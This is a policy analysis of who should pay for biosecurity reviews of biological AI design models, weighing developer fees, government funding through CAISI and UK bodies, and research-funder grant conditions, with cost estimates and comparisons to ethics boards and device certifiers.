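Screening can also miss new sequences. Most current software checks for similarity to known threats, and a protein designed from scratch may not resemble any of them. Rivera cites a study in which several programs missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned, before the developers updated the programs. The later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that many such redesigns would not have functioned, but better models could change that. One response is to predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles. Rivera and Curtis and colleagues all want the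 government to fund this. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, an early Google DeepMind system that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins. The mark could help suppliers recognise designs from any tool that uses the system.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concludes in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that no single measure can close these gaps. Rivera also warns against relying on screening alone, because it comes late in the process and no safeguard catches everything. Screening is probably a better use of public money than reviewing the many models that would pass anyway. But it is a poor substitute for reviewing the few models that might design something dangerous that screeners cannot recognise, and a narrow review programme should prioritise those models.

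### Who pays to find the exceptions

Supporters of a narrow scope mostly look to government to decide which models are exempt. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed that the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, should regularly review the scientific literature for risky biological tools. Rivera wants CAISI to work with researchers to decide which capabilities should trigger further review. Curtis and colleagues ask NIST or other agencies for standard assessment tools and free-standing expert advice that labs could use before they build a model. Triage would be a small public expense, at roughly $500,000 a year for 800 models.

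Labs could instead do their own triage. Almost any lab could spare half a day of a researcher's time, but a lab that might then have to pay for a full review has a reason to understate its model's capabilities. Public triage based on published papers has a milder form of the same problem, since the lab writes the paper. Random full reviews of exempt models would help deter understatement, provided the lab didn't have to pay for them.

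Even Bloomfield and colleagues, who want mandatory review, would limit it to a narrow class of models, so the remaining dispute is largely about who pays for a few dozen reviews a year. If developers had to pay, a few labs would bear nearly the whole cost of the programme.

### When a small, cheap model turns out to be dangerous

A mistaken exemption is hard to correct. Suppose a university lab releases a small model with open weights, and a year later another group finds that it can design working toxins. Officials can warn DNA suppliers and ask software developers to update their screening, but this protects only against orders placed with suppliers that screen. The lab has broken no rule and probably has no money to contribute, so the public pays for the response and bears the risk. This is a good reason for the public to pay for triage and to fund it adequately.

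A model can also become more dangerous after it has been correctly exempted. Rivera notes that soon after the original Evo was released, researchers retrained it on the kinds of virus Arc had left out of the training data. An exemption should therefore apply only to a particular version and its stated training data. Anyone who retrained the model on data from dangerous pathogens would have to submit the new version for triage. Adapted models are common, so the programme would need to make this check quick and free.

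Doubtful models should go to full review before release because mistakes are so hard to undo. If this sent another 20 models a year to computer-based review, the programme would cost about $1.2 million more.

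## The case for making developers pay

Even if most academic models were exempt, a few dozen a year would still need a full review. If developers had to pay, each review would cost them about $60,000 if done on a computer, or $210,000 with laboratory tests. Large AI companies already pay for some outside evaluation, and six have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but most university labs would struggle to do the same.

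### The polluter-pays argument

The main argument comes from environmental policy. In 1972 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the principle that polluters should pay to prevent and control their pollution. Like a polluter, a lab that releases a model capable of designing viruses creates a risk for people who had no say in the decision. The lab gains publications and perhaps future funding from the release, so it seems fair for the lab to pay to find out whether the release is safe.

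A fee could also influence a lab's decisions before it trains a model. A lab that expects to pay $60,000 if it trains a model on human viruses has a reason to ask whether it needs those data. Labs would also save about $1,250 for every day of expert time they spare the reviewer, for example by documenting their training data properly.

A review fee is a cruder incentive than a pollution charge, which rises with the amount of pollution. A review costs roughly the same whether the model is harmless or dangerous, so a flat fee on every release would discourage harmless releases as much as careless ones. Open models also bring benefits that their developers can't charge for. A drug company may be able to download a university's model, develop a product with it and pay the university nothing. The economic argument for charging developers for the risks they create for others also supports rewarding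 them for these benefits.

Making developers pay would spare taxpayers the cost of reviewing companies' models. Taxpayers would save much less when a university lab pays, because the lab's money often comes from public grants.

The last argument is that paying customers attract reviewers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than 60 times the estimated cost of a selective programme for biological models. But this money is for evaluating models like Anthropic's, and the tests mostly don't transfer to biological models. The spending could make reviews of university models harder to buy if companies hire the few specialists who can do them.

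### How large AI companies pay for review

The White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later reports call SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

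The companies also have wide discretion over whom they hire. The accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter requirements. Desai also warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

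Evaluators' access is improving. Anthropic has begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The terms still give Anthropic considerable control over what the public learns. METR was able to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

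Developers also influence what evaluators examine. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a system in which access varies by developer, companies often set the scope of testing, and nothing obliges them to act on the findings. SecureBio has direct experience of this system because it has tested several models before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, likewise describes developers choosing when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that European regulation still leaves companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks.

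Evaluators have tried to protect their independence through their contracts. SecureBio chooses its own methods and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential information from a public report, but not unfavourable findings. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations also asked for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A developer could meet that condition by paying the full fee before the work begins. Other industries have better evidence on whether such terms are enough to stop paid reviewers from slanting their findings.

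Donors still pay for part of the outside evaluation of AI companies, including some of the world's richest. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs and accepts no money for its other assessments. The evaluation nonprofit Transluce may accept payment from developers, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that it had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. Personal donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI made up 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025.

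### Why the arrangement fits universities badly

The cost of a review depends on the model and the tests, not on the size of the project. The table compares three possible bills with the money available to different developers. The $660,000 bill includes a new set of tests. The university group's budget is an assumption.

| Developer | Money per year | $60,000 review on a computer | $210,000 review with laboratory tests | $660,000 review with new computer tests |
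|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | About $1 billion | 0.006% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| University group | $2 million | 3% | 10.5% | 33% |
| University scientist's unrestricted funding from Arc | $200,000 | 30% | 105% | 330% |

A company can raise its prices to cover the cost of a review, but a lab that gives its model away has no sales to recover it from. The lab could charge commercial users or keep the weights private, but other researchers would then lose some of the benefit of open release. The incentives that might persuade a company to pay are also weaker for such a lab. SecureBio proposes requiring independent biological tests for any model that the US government buys or deploys, and offering legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems. The testing requirement would matter little to a lab that has nothing to sell, though a university's lawyers might value the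 legal protection.

Timing is another problem. A lab usually applies for a grant before it knows what its model will be able to do, so it can't tell whether to budget for a review. By the time the model is ready, the grant may have ended and the student who built it may have left. A lab that retrains its model a year later may need a second review and have no project funding left to pay for it.

Universities are in one respect easier to review than AI companies, because reviewers need less internal access. METR needed internal access to Anthropic because it was assessing the company's research as well as its products. Someone reviewing a university's protein model mainly needs the model, its code and a description of the training data, much of which the lab plans to publish anyway. AI companies' review contracts are therefore a poor guide to what a university would pay.

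### What ethics boards and device certifiers charge

Research ethics boards, which approve studies on human subjects, are one model for charging companies but not academics. Many US universities bill a company for this review when it sponsors a clinical trial at their hospitals, but don't bill a local investigator whose study has no commercial sponsor. A company commonly pays between $2,000 and $5,000 for the first review, less for an annual renewal, and a few hundred dollars for an amendment. The university covers most of the remaining cost of running the board.

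The principle of charging whoever is being reviewed would transfer from ethics boards to biological AI models more easily than the boards' fees would. Ethics boards mostly read documents, and many of their members are university staff who volunteer their time. A computer-based review of a model would cost at least twelve times as much as the first review of a trial. There are also fewer companies to bill, because most of the developers are universities. A university's own board would not count as a third party for a model the university built.

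Medical devices in the European Union are a closer match because the reviewer is an outside organisation that does technical work. For most devices above the lowest risk class, the manufacturer chooses and pays a "notified body", a certifier approved by a national authority. EU law requires these bodies to publish their standard fees and to consider the interests of small and medium-sized firms when setting them. Most list hourly or daily rates, commonly a few hundred euros an hour. At €300 an hour, 100 hours of work would cost €30,000, and a complicated device can take much longer.

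EU law also lets a hospital that makes a device for its own patients avoid outside certification if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that it doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity. A similar rule for biological models would exempt those that never leave the lab. It would do little for academic developers, because they usually want to share their work, and releasing a model openly means transferring it to others.

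### Sliding scales and payment above a risk threshold

A sliding scale would tie the fee to the developer's budget or to the cost of training the model. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, to a common fund. At the same rate, a lab that spent $500,000 on a model would owe $250, which would buy less than two hours of an expert's time.

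A sliding scale makes developer-pays affordable for universities only if someone else covers the discount. Suppose university labs built 30 of the 40 models that needed a full review each year, and paid a tenth of the $60,000 price. The shortfall would be $1.62 million. If the developers of the other ten models covered it, they would pay an extra $162,000 per model, nearly three times the price of the review itself. Reviewers could instead subsidise universities with donations, as SecureBio does when it works without charge, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the field.

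Another fix is to charge only the developers whose models are worrying enough to need a full review. EU device law does something similar by letting manufacturers certify most of the lowest-risk devices themselves. If the public paid for triage, about 760 of 800 developers would owe nothing. This also fits the polluter-pays argument better than a flat fee, because a lab could often avoid the charge by leaving out dangerous training data. But it would also penalise labs that need those data to design vaccines, and it would not help the 40 developers that had to pay.

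### Sharing the cost

If labs shared those 40 bills in advance, the full reviews and laboratory tests would cost them an average of about $4,900 per model across all 800 models. A lab could budget for that amount much more easily than for a small chance of owing $210,000.

Businesses have organised inspection for themselves before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It grew into the first of the TÜVs, the German inspection organisations that now certify cars and medical devices. Boiler owners had a stronger motive than protein designers do, because a faulty boiler was likely to kill their workers and wreck their buildings, while most of the harm from a misused model would fall on strangers.

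A consortium such as Rosetta Commons could buy reviews for its members. It has more than 70, so two computer-based reviews a year would cost each member about $1,700, and a new $600,000 set of tests would add about $8,600 per member. Members would all have access to the same tests, and a reviewer might offer a discount for steady work. But members that never build risky models would be subsidising those that do, and some might object or leave. Many small labs also don't belong to a consortium.

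The host university could pay instead, from the overheads that funders add to grants for buildings, administration and other shared costs. If its labs released ten models a year, the university could expect one full review every two years and an average bill of about $49,000 a year, including occasional laboratory tests. That is a small share of overheads at a large research university, which can receive more than $100 million a year. The university also outlasts any one grant, which solves the timing problem. This is probably the best fix for large universities. Small ones would find it harder to pay, and overheads could be cut. In 2025 the US government tried to cap them at 15% on health research grants, but courts blocked the cap.

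### Which nonprofits could pay without help

One reasonable standard is that a review should cost less than 1% of a developer's annual budget. By that standard, an organisation would need an annual budget of $6 million to afford a computer-based review, or $66 million if it also had to pay for a new set of computer tests. It would need $21 million for a review with laboratory tests.

Biohub easily passes the test at every level. The Arc Institute probably passes at the first two, since its founding donors' $650 million, spread over ten years, would provide $65 million a year. The Institute for Protein Design could probably afford a computer-based review if its donors and funders let it spend their money that way. A university group with $2 million a year would fail at even the lowest level, though its model could be more dangerous than anything Biohub releases.

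## The case for government funding

A university group with $2 million a year may be unable to pay for a review that mainly protects other people. Supporters of government funding want those people to pay through their taxes, because no lab or reviewer could bill each of them. Fully reviewing about 40 models a year would cost roughly $6 million, which is a small sum for a national government but more than half of what the United States now gives its AI testing centre.

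### When a review is worth its cost

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and if no supplier can exclude people who don't pay. Protection from an engineered outbreak fits this definition. Tests for biological models nearly fit it too, once the tests' developers publish the code.

A short calculation shows when a government should want a review. The developer gains v from releasing a model, including the monetary value it places on the resulting reputation. The public gains b, after subtracting any harm that no review could prevent. The review costs c and reduces expected harm (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) by r.

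A review is worth buying when r, the expected loss it prevents, is greater than c, its cost. A full review on a computer costs an estimated $60,000. The other figures here are hypothetical. If a model flagged by triage has one chance in 2,000 of contributing to a $1 billion disaster, and a review would prevent the disaster 40% of the time, then r is $200,000 and the review is worth $140,000 more than it costs. For an ordinary model with one chance in 100,000, r is $4,000, so a full review would cost $56,000 more than it is worth.

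The answer depends heavily on guesses. The review breaks even at one chance in about 6,700 for a $1 billion disaster, and at one in 6.7 million for a $1 trillion disaster. COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so someone who thinks a biological model could plausibly help start a pandemic will want many more reviews than someone who expects a small local attack at worst. Reviews can also do harm by delaying or wrongly blocking a useful model, and an estimate of r should subtract that harm.

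If review were voluntary, a developer would compare its cost, c, with only the developer's own share of the benefit, r. A lab that expected to bear 1% of the loss, perhaps through lawsuits, would value the review at $2,000 and decline to spend $60,000 on it. Governments have a milder version of the same problem. A government that counted only the quarter of the harm falling on its own residents would value the review at $50,000 and also decline. *AI and biosecurity* found that a handful of countries host most developers, so their governments could agree to share the cost.

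### Which useful models a charge would stop

If the law requires a review and the developer has to pay for it, the developer will release the model only if its own benefit from release is greater than the cost of the review. The charge therefore stops a model that is worth releasing for society whenever the review costs more than the developer's own benefit but less than the combined benefit to the developer and everyone else.

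In each of the table's three invented examples, r is $200,000, so releasing the model without a review would be worse than releasing it with one.

| Hypothetical model | Developer's gain (v) | Public's gain (b) | Net value after review (v + b − c) | If the developer pays | If the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's drug-design model | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,440,000 | Released | Released |
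| University's enzyme-design model | $40,000 | $400,000 | $380,000 | Not released | Released |
| University's minor update | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 | Not released | Released |

If developers pay, only the company releases its model, for a net value of $1.44 million. If the government pays, all three developers release their models and the net value is $1.81 million, a gain of $370,000. But taxes discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax causes 25 cents of such losses, funding the three reviews causes $45,000 in losses and reduces the gain to $325,000.

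The example also shows two weaknesses of free review. The company would have released its model anyway, so paying for its review only changes who bears the cost. The minor update isn't worth the cost of reviewing it, but because review is free, its developer has no reason to hold it back. A $25,000 charge would solve the second problem by stopping the update but not the enzyme model. But no official would know v precisely enough in practice to set the right charge.

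The calculation probably understates the difficulty for universities. A lab might value a release at far more than $60,000, in citations and future grants, and still be unable to pay for the review, because it has no money for it and can't borrow against citations. But some labs would find the money, and nobody seems to have measured v for academic biological models. The argument for public funding is therefore sound in principle, but the number of useful models that a charge would stop is unknown.

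### What advocates want governments to do

Bloomfield and colleagues want a US federal agency to be able to require an independent evaluation before release and impose safety measures if needed. They would start with models that meet either of two tests. The first covers models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for which they suggest a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is about 100 times the number used in the largest biology-specific training runs that Epoch AI found, so this test would currently catch few if any specialised models. The second covers models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that are not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread in a pandemic.

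The second test could easily apply to a university lab. Bloomfield and colleagues want the process to be "adequately funded to ensure speedy review", but they don't say who should pay. Congress could meet that condition with tax money or industry fees. They insist that review should apply regardless of who funded the research, so a government that relied only on conditions in its own grants would miss some of the models they worry about. They also want officials to set the thresholds for concern in advance and to start from a presumption of openness.

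Pannu (2025), a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security who worked on the same proposal, made a similar case to Congress in December 2025 in written testimony titled *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. Pannu asked Congress to let CAISI define which capabilities of biological models are a serious concern. CAISI would need enough staff to revise the list at least every six months. It would also develop ways to evaluate models before development and before release, and link the results to standards for reducing risk. For example, the standard for a model that could reliably design working viruses of many kinds might be to keep its code and weights private.

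Pannu told the committee that CAISI was already testing large language models with the leading AI companies, while biological models had "not received the same treatment". Pannu gave no budget in the testimony for testing biological models, but did ask for federal support for secure computing environments where researchers could work with sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers might be able to use the same facilities, which would cut the cost of handling a hazardous model.

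The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that CAISI test the most powerful biological design tools, including those from universities and nonprofits, and gives Evo 2 as an example. CAISI might have to change its policy to do this, because it had recently narrowed its focus to commercial systems and it was unclear whether that included models from nonprofits. CSIS suggests borrowing expertise from a federal task force on AI testing that includes the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, and from AI safety institutes in other countries.

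CSIS would choose models for review using proxies such as computing power and training dataset size. This would keep the programme cheap but miss small models like RFdiffusion. Triaging models by capability could identify them.

### What the United States pays for now

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

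The White House has asked for more than the bill would authorise. Its fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). FedScoop (2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources. A selective review programme would need about nine specialists, roughly a quarter of the new posts.

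| CAISI's annual budget | Status of the figure | Share that a $6 million review programme would take |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Maximum for fiscal year 2026 | 60% |
| $20 million | House committee's bill | 30% |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 22% |
| $100 million | Withdrawn amendment | 6% |

None of these figures includes a stated sum for biological AI models. The House Science Committee says the requested increase would pay for evaluating "evolving AI systems" from the United States and abroad, and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. The same request would cut NIST's spending on biotechnology and biomanufacturing by $19 million, to $38 million, and the amount cut would fund the review programme for three years.

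CAISI has done some preparatory work. Its predecessor asked the public how developers should build and use chemical and biological models responsibly in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information Related to Responsible Development*, the request that Curtis and colleagues answered. NIST has since looked for companies that could host open-weight models for CAISI to test, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. The same computers could presumably run an open protein model, but CAISI would still have to pay the biologists.

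### What the United Kingdom pays for now

The UK spends much more than the US. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. A $6 million programme would use 7.5% of that. The institute has advertised for a specialist in biological models, so some public money is going to this field. But most of its known biological contracts concern general-purpose AI, and it does not appear to offer university labs a free review.

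In October 2026 the British government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, "backed by up to £300mn". The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from the government, £100 million from OpenAI and up to £100 million from Anthropic. The companies are contributing credits for using their models, access to restricted models, computing power from OpenAI and technical support from Anthropic. These contributions cannot pay a virologist's salary, and the credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value.

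| Organisation | Public money | Company commitments | Review of academic biological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026 | None in the budget figure | No dedicated budget announced |
| AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | None in the budget figure | No free review service announced |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, over an unstated period | Up to £200 million in credits, access and support | Not among its stated aims |

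The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent nonprofit whose mission also includes preventing biological threats, so it could take on model review later. At $1.30 to the pound, its public money would cover a $6 million programme for more than 20 years. However, it plans to work with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, which both build biological models. If it became a reviewer, it would need rules for judging its partners' products.

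### A free testing laboratory for nanomedicines

The United States already has a public laboratory that tests other people's inventions. The National Cancer Institute set up the Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory in 2004 with NIST and the Food and Drug Administration. Many scientists were then designing tiny particles to carry cancer drugs into tumours, but few university groups had the equipment to show that the particles were safe enough to try in patients. Groups also used different tests, so regulators found it hard to compare results.

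A developer applies with a description of the particle and any early evidence that it works. If the laboratory accepts the application, the developer sends samples and the staff run a series of tests called the Assay Cascade. They measure the particle's size, surface and purity, check whether it damages blood cells or provokes the immune system, and may then test it in animals. The laboratory has traditionally not charged accepted applicants, whether from universities or companies. The developer gets the data and can use them in an application to begin human trials.

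The laboratory also publishes its testing protocols, so other scientists can use them without applying. Testing many groups' particles has allowed its staff to identify common mistakes, such as contamination with bacterial toxins, and warn the field about them. A public reviewer of biological models could do the same. If it found that developers often accidentally left dangerous sequences in their training data, it could publish a tool to remove them.

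The Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory has outlasted several changes of government. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) still describes it as funded by the National Cancer Institute, with more than 20 years of experience. It is part of a national laboratory that a contractor runs for the government, so public funding doesn't require government employees to do the testing. Its report for 2023 described a new way of applying, intended to reach more developers, which suggests that free testing had not overwhelmed the laboratory.

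The comparison has limits because developers of nanomedicines want their products tested. Good results help them get permission for trials and attract investors, and regulators will ask for the data anyway. A protein-model developer gains less from a review and risks being told not to release the model. If review were free but voluntary, only the careful labs might apply. The nanotechnology laboratory can also choose which applicants to help, whereas a mandatory programme would have to review every model that triage flagged.

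### Free access for researchers who publish

The Department of Energy has a different rule, based on whether scientists intend to publish their results. It runs more than two dozen research facilities that outside scientists can use, including powerful X-ray sources that biologists use to work out the shapes of proteins. Scientists submit proposals, outside experts rank them, and the facility gives machine time to the best ones. Users who intend to publish pay nothing for the time, though they usually cover their own travel and any special supplies. Those who want to keep their results private pay the full cost, including staff and overheads.

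Publicly funded research facilities, such as X-ray sources, are free for users who publish their results, because taxpayers get new public knowledge in return. Users who keep their results to themselves have to pay. This applies regardless of wealth, so a drug company can use an X-ray source for free if it publishes, and a university has to pay if it does secret work for a client.

A review programme could copy this rule and charge only the developers that keep their models private or sell them. With 40 reviews a year, each would cost about $100,000, including its share of the cost of the tests. If ten of the 40 developers paid this amount, the programme would recover $1 million of its $6 million.

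But copying the rule exactly would create a bad incentive. A lab would get a free review if it released its weights openly and a $100,000 bill if it kept them private, even if the model was dangerous and should stay private. It would be better to require developers to let the reviewer reuse the tests and publish its conclusions, leaving out anything hazardous. A lab that followed advice to withhold its weights would then keep its free review.

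### Budget cuts

A programme that relies on annual budgets can lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its work. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House proposed cutting NIST by $325 million, or nearly 30%, according to CSIS. Congress instead gave NIST more than in the previous year, even without counting one-off projects that its members had chosen. For 2027, the White House proposed a 53.8% cut, mostly from ending the one-off projects. Excluding those projects, the proposed cut is still about 28%. A Senate bill would provide $1.1 billion, about $250 million more than the request, according to a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

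CAISI would have gained money under the White House's plan while the rest of NIST lost it, so a popular programme can survive inside a shrinking agency. Even so, $6 million is easy to cut from a budget because few people would notice. Congress could reduce the risk by providing several years of funding at once. It should also decide in advance what happens if the money runs out, because a budget cut would stop labs from releasing flagged models if they still needed a review to publish.

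### Queues and rationing

Even a modest shortage of money causes long delays. Suppose triage flags 40 models a year and the budget covers 30 reviews. The queue would grow by ten models a year, so after three years 30 would be waiting and a newly flagged model would wait a year for review. By then another group might have published a similar model in a country without the rule.

Free services often attract more applicants than they can serve, which is why the Department of Energy has to rank proposals. This is less of a problem for mandatory review because triage, rather than the developer's choice, determines which models need it. Free review would still increase demand somewhat, since labs would have less reason to avoid sensitive training data or to combine several small updates into one release.

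If the programme had to ration reviews, it would review the most worrying models first, because ranking them by scientific merit, as the X-ray sources do, would make little sense. Labs with mildly worrying models would then wait longest, although they would be the most likely to pass. To help them, the law could give the programme 60 days and let a lab publish if it heard nothing by then. That should be enough time, since two reviewers could do 40 days of expert work in about four weeks. The programme would still have to finish reviewing the few models that triage rated most dangerous, however long that took, because releasing them by default would defeat the purpose of review.

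### Subsidies for rich institutes

Free review for everyone would help organisations that don't need it. Biohub has a budget of about $1 billion a year and could pay for all 40 computer-based reviews with 0.24% of it. Biohub also releases its models openly, so it would not have to pay under the Department of Energy's rule. In the earlier calculation, its v is almost certainly above c, and a subsidy wouldn't change which models it releases.

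Government funding would waste fairly little money on developers that could afford their own reviews. If ten of the 40 models came from companies and rich institutes, their reviews would cost taxpayers $600,000 a year, or $1 million with a share of the tests. Charging these developers would require someone to check budgets, send bills and settle disputes, but it would probably still be worth doing, partly because taxpayers may object to paying for billionaires' institutes even when the sums are small. A budget limit would be simple to apply. Under the 1% standard, developers with budgets below $6 million a year would pay nothing.

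### Political control

A government that pays for reviews can also interfere with them. ABC News reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The administration has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

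Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither side has evidence that anyone has changed a finding. Still, the centre mixes technical and political aims in its budget request, seeking $5 million to evaluate frontier models and promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

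University labs have a further reason to worry, because the government that reviewed their models would also fund much of their research. An administration in dispute with a university could delay reviews of the university's models, and the university might not dare to complain. The government could reduce this risk by paying outside reviewers under multi-year contracts that fix the methods in advance and allow appeals to an independent panel. The law could also require each reviewer to publish its conclusion within a set time, except for details that would help an attacker.

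## The case for research funders requiring and paying for review

University labs depend on research funders, who already set conditions on their grants. Funders could add a condition that if a grant helps to build a model that is flagged in triage, an outside body must review the model before its release, at the funder's expense. When the funder is a federal agency, taxpayers still pay, but the money comes from a research budget instead of a testing centre's, and the agency can enforce the requirement by withholding grants.

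### What funders can do

A funder can question a lab's training data and release plans before the lab trains the model, while both are still easy to change. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) say developers should consider biosecurity risks during development. A lab that expects to need access controls can then budget for them.

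Large funders could also afford the reviews. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of health research, awarded $34 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026). A selective programme costing $6 million a year would take less than 0.02% of that amount, but 60% of CAISI's maximum budget. The National Science Foundation has less money to spare. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting its budget by 54.7% and a House committee proposed cutting it by 20%, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026).

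A funder's strongest threat is to refuse the next grant. Suppose a university group gets its entire $2 million a year from federal life sciences grants. If it lost them for five years, it would lose $10 million, more than 160 times the price of a computer-based review. Funders could also offer rewards, such as favouring applicants who plan evaluations, as Curtis and colleagues suggest.

### The US policy on high-risk research

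The United States already uses grant conditions to control dangerous experiments. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that might have such a result needs a review first.

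A scientist who applies for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the project might fall under these rules. If it might, a committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five expert members, helps analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the committee and the scientist prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A single independent body of officials and experts, which the federal agencies set up together, then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The committee checks the plan at least once a year after the project starts.

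The federal agencies are responsible for the independent body. The institution has to set up its committee, train its researchers every year and keep records, and the policy has no provision on who pays for this. Universities will probably use their general funds. The 2024 policy it replaces put a similar burden on them. It required grant applicants to "develop the necessary infrastructure and personnel" (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

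Agencies must write the policy into the terms of their life sciences grants. A scientist or institution that breaks the terms can immediately lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, which would make it easier to sue them for fraud over a false statement. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. This would work much like random full reviews of AI models that triage had cleared.

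Almost none of this applies to building a biological AI model. The policy covers computer work only once a proposal includes "plans to create or modify a biological agent" that meets its definitions. Otherwise, "purely computational (i.e., in silico) research", including the development of models and software, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person that the government lists as a threat. Federally funded institutions must still check all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions, which count bioinformatics as life sciences. A lab building a genome model would therefore probably have to declare that the work was not dangerous, but it could do so without testing the model.

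Under the policy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group of agencies to "monitor advancements at the intersection of biological sciences and artificial intelligence". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review how scientists use AI, but the policy assigns it only monitoring and gives it no budget, deadline or power to require tests. Its findings could still lead to wider rules, because the White House must review the policy at least every four years.

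The policy's rollout also shows that requiring review before the reviewers are ready can delay research. Projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until it issues its own guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed that guidance as pending in mid-November, just before the deadline. A funder that required reviews of AI models without first hiring reviewers could delay harmless models in the same way.

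### How a grant would cover the fee

A research grant covers direct and indirect costs. Direct costs belong to one project and include salaries, supplies and computing time. To cover indirect costs, or overheads, agencies add a percentage of most of the direct costs, at a rate each university negotiates with the government. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of 354 institutions in which the negotiated rate averaged 58%.

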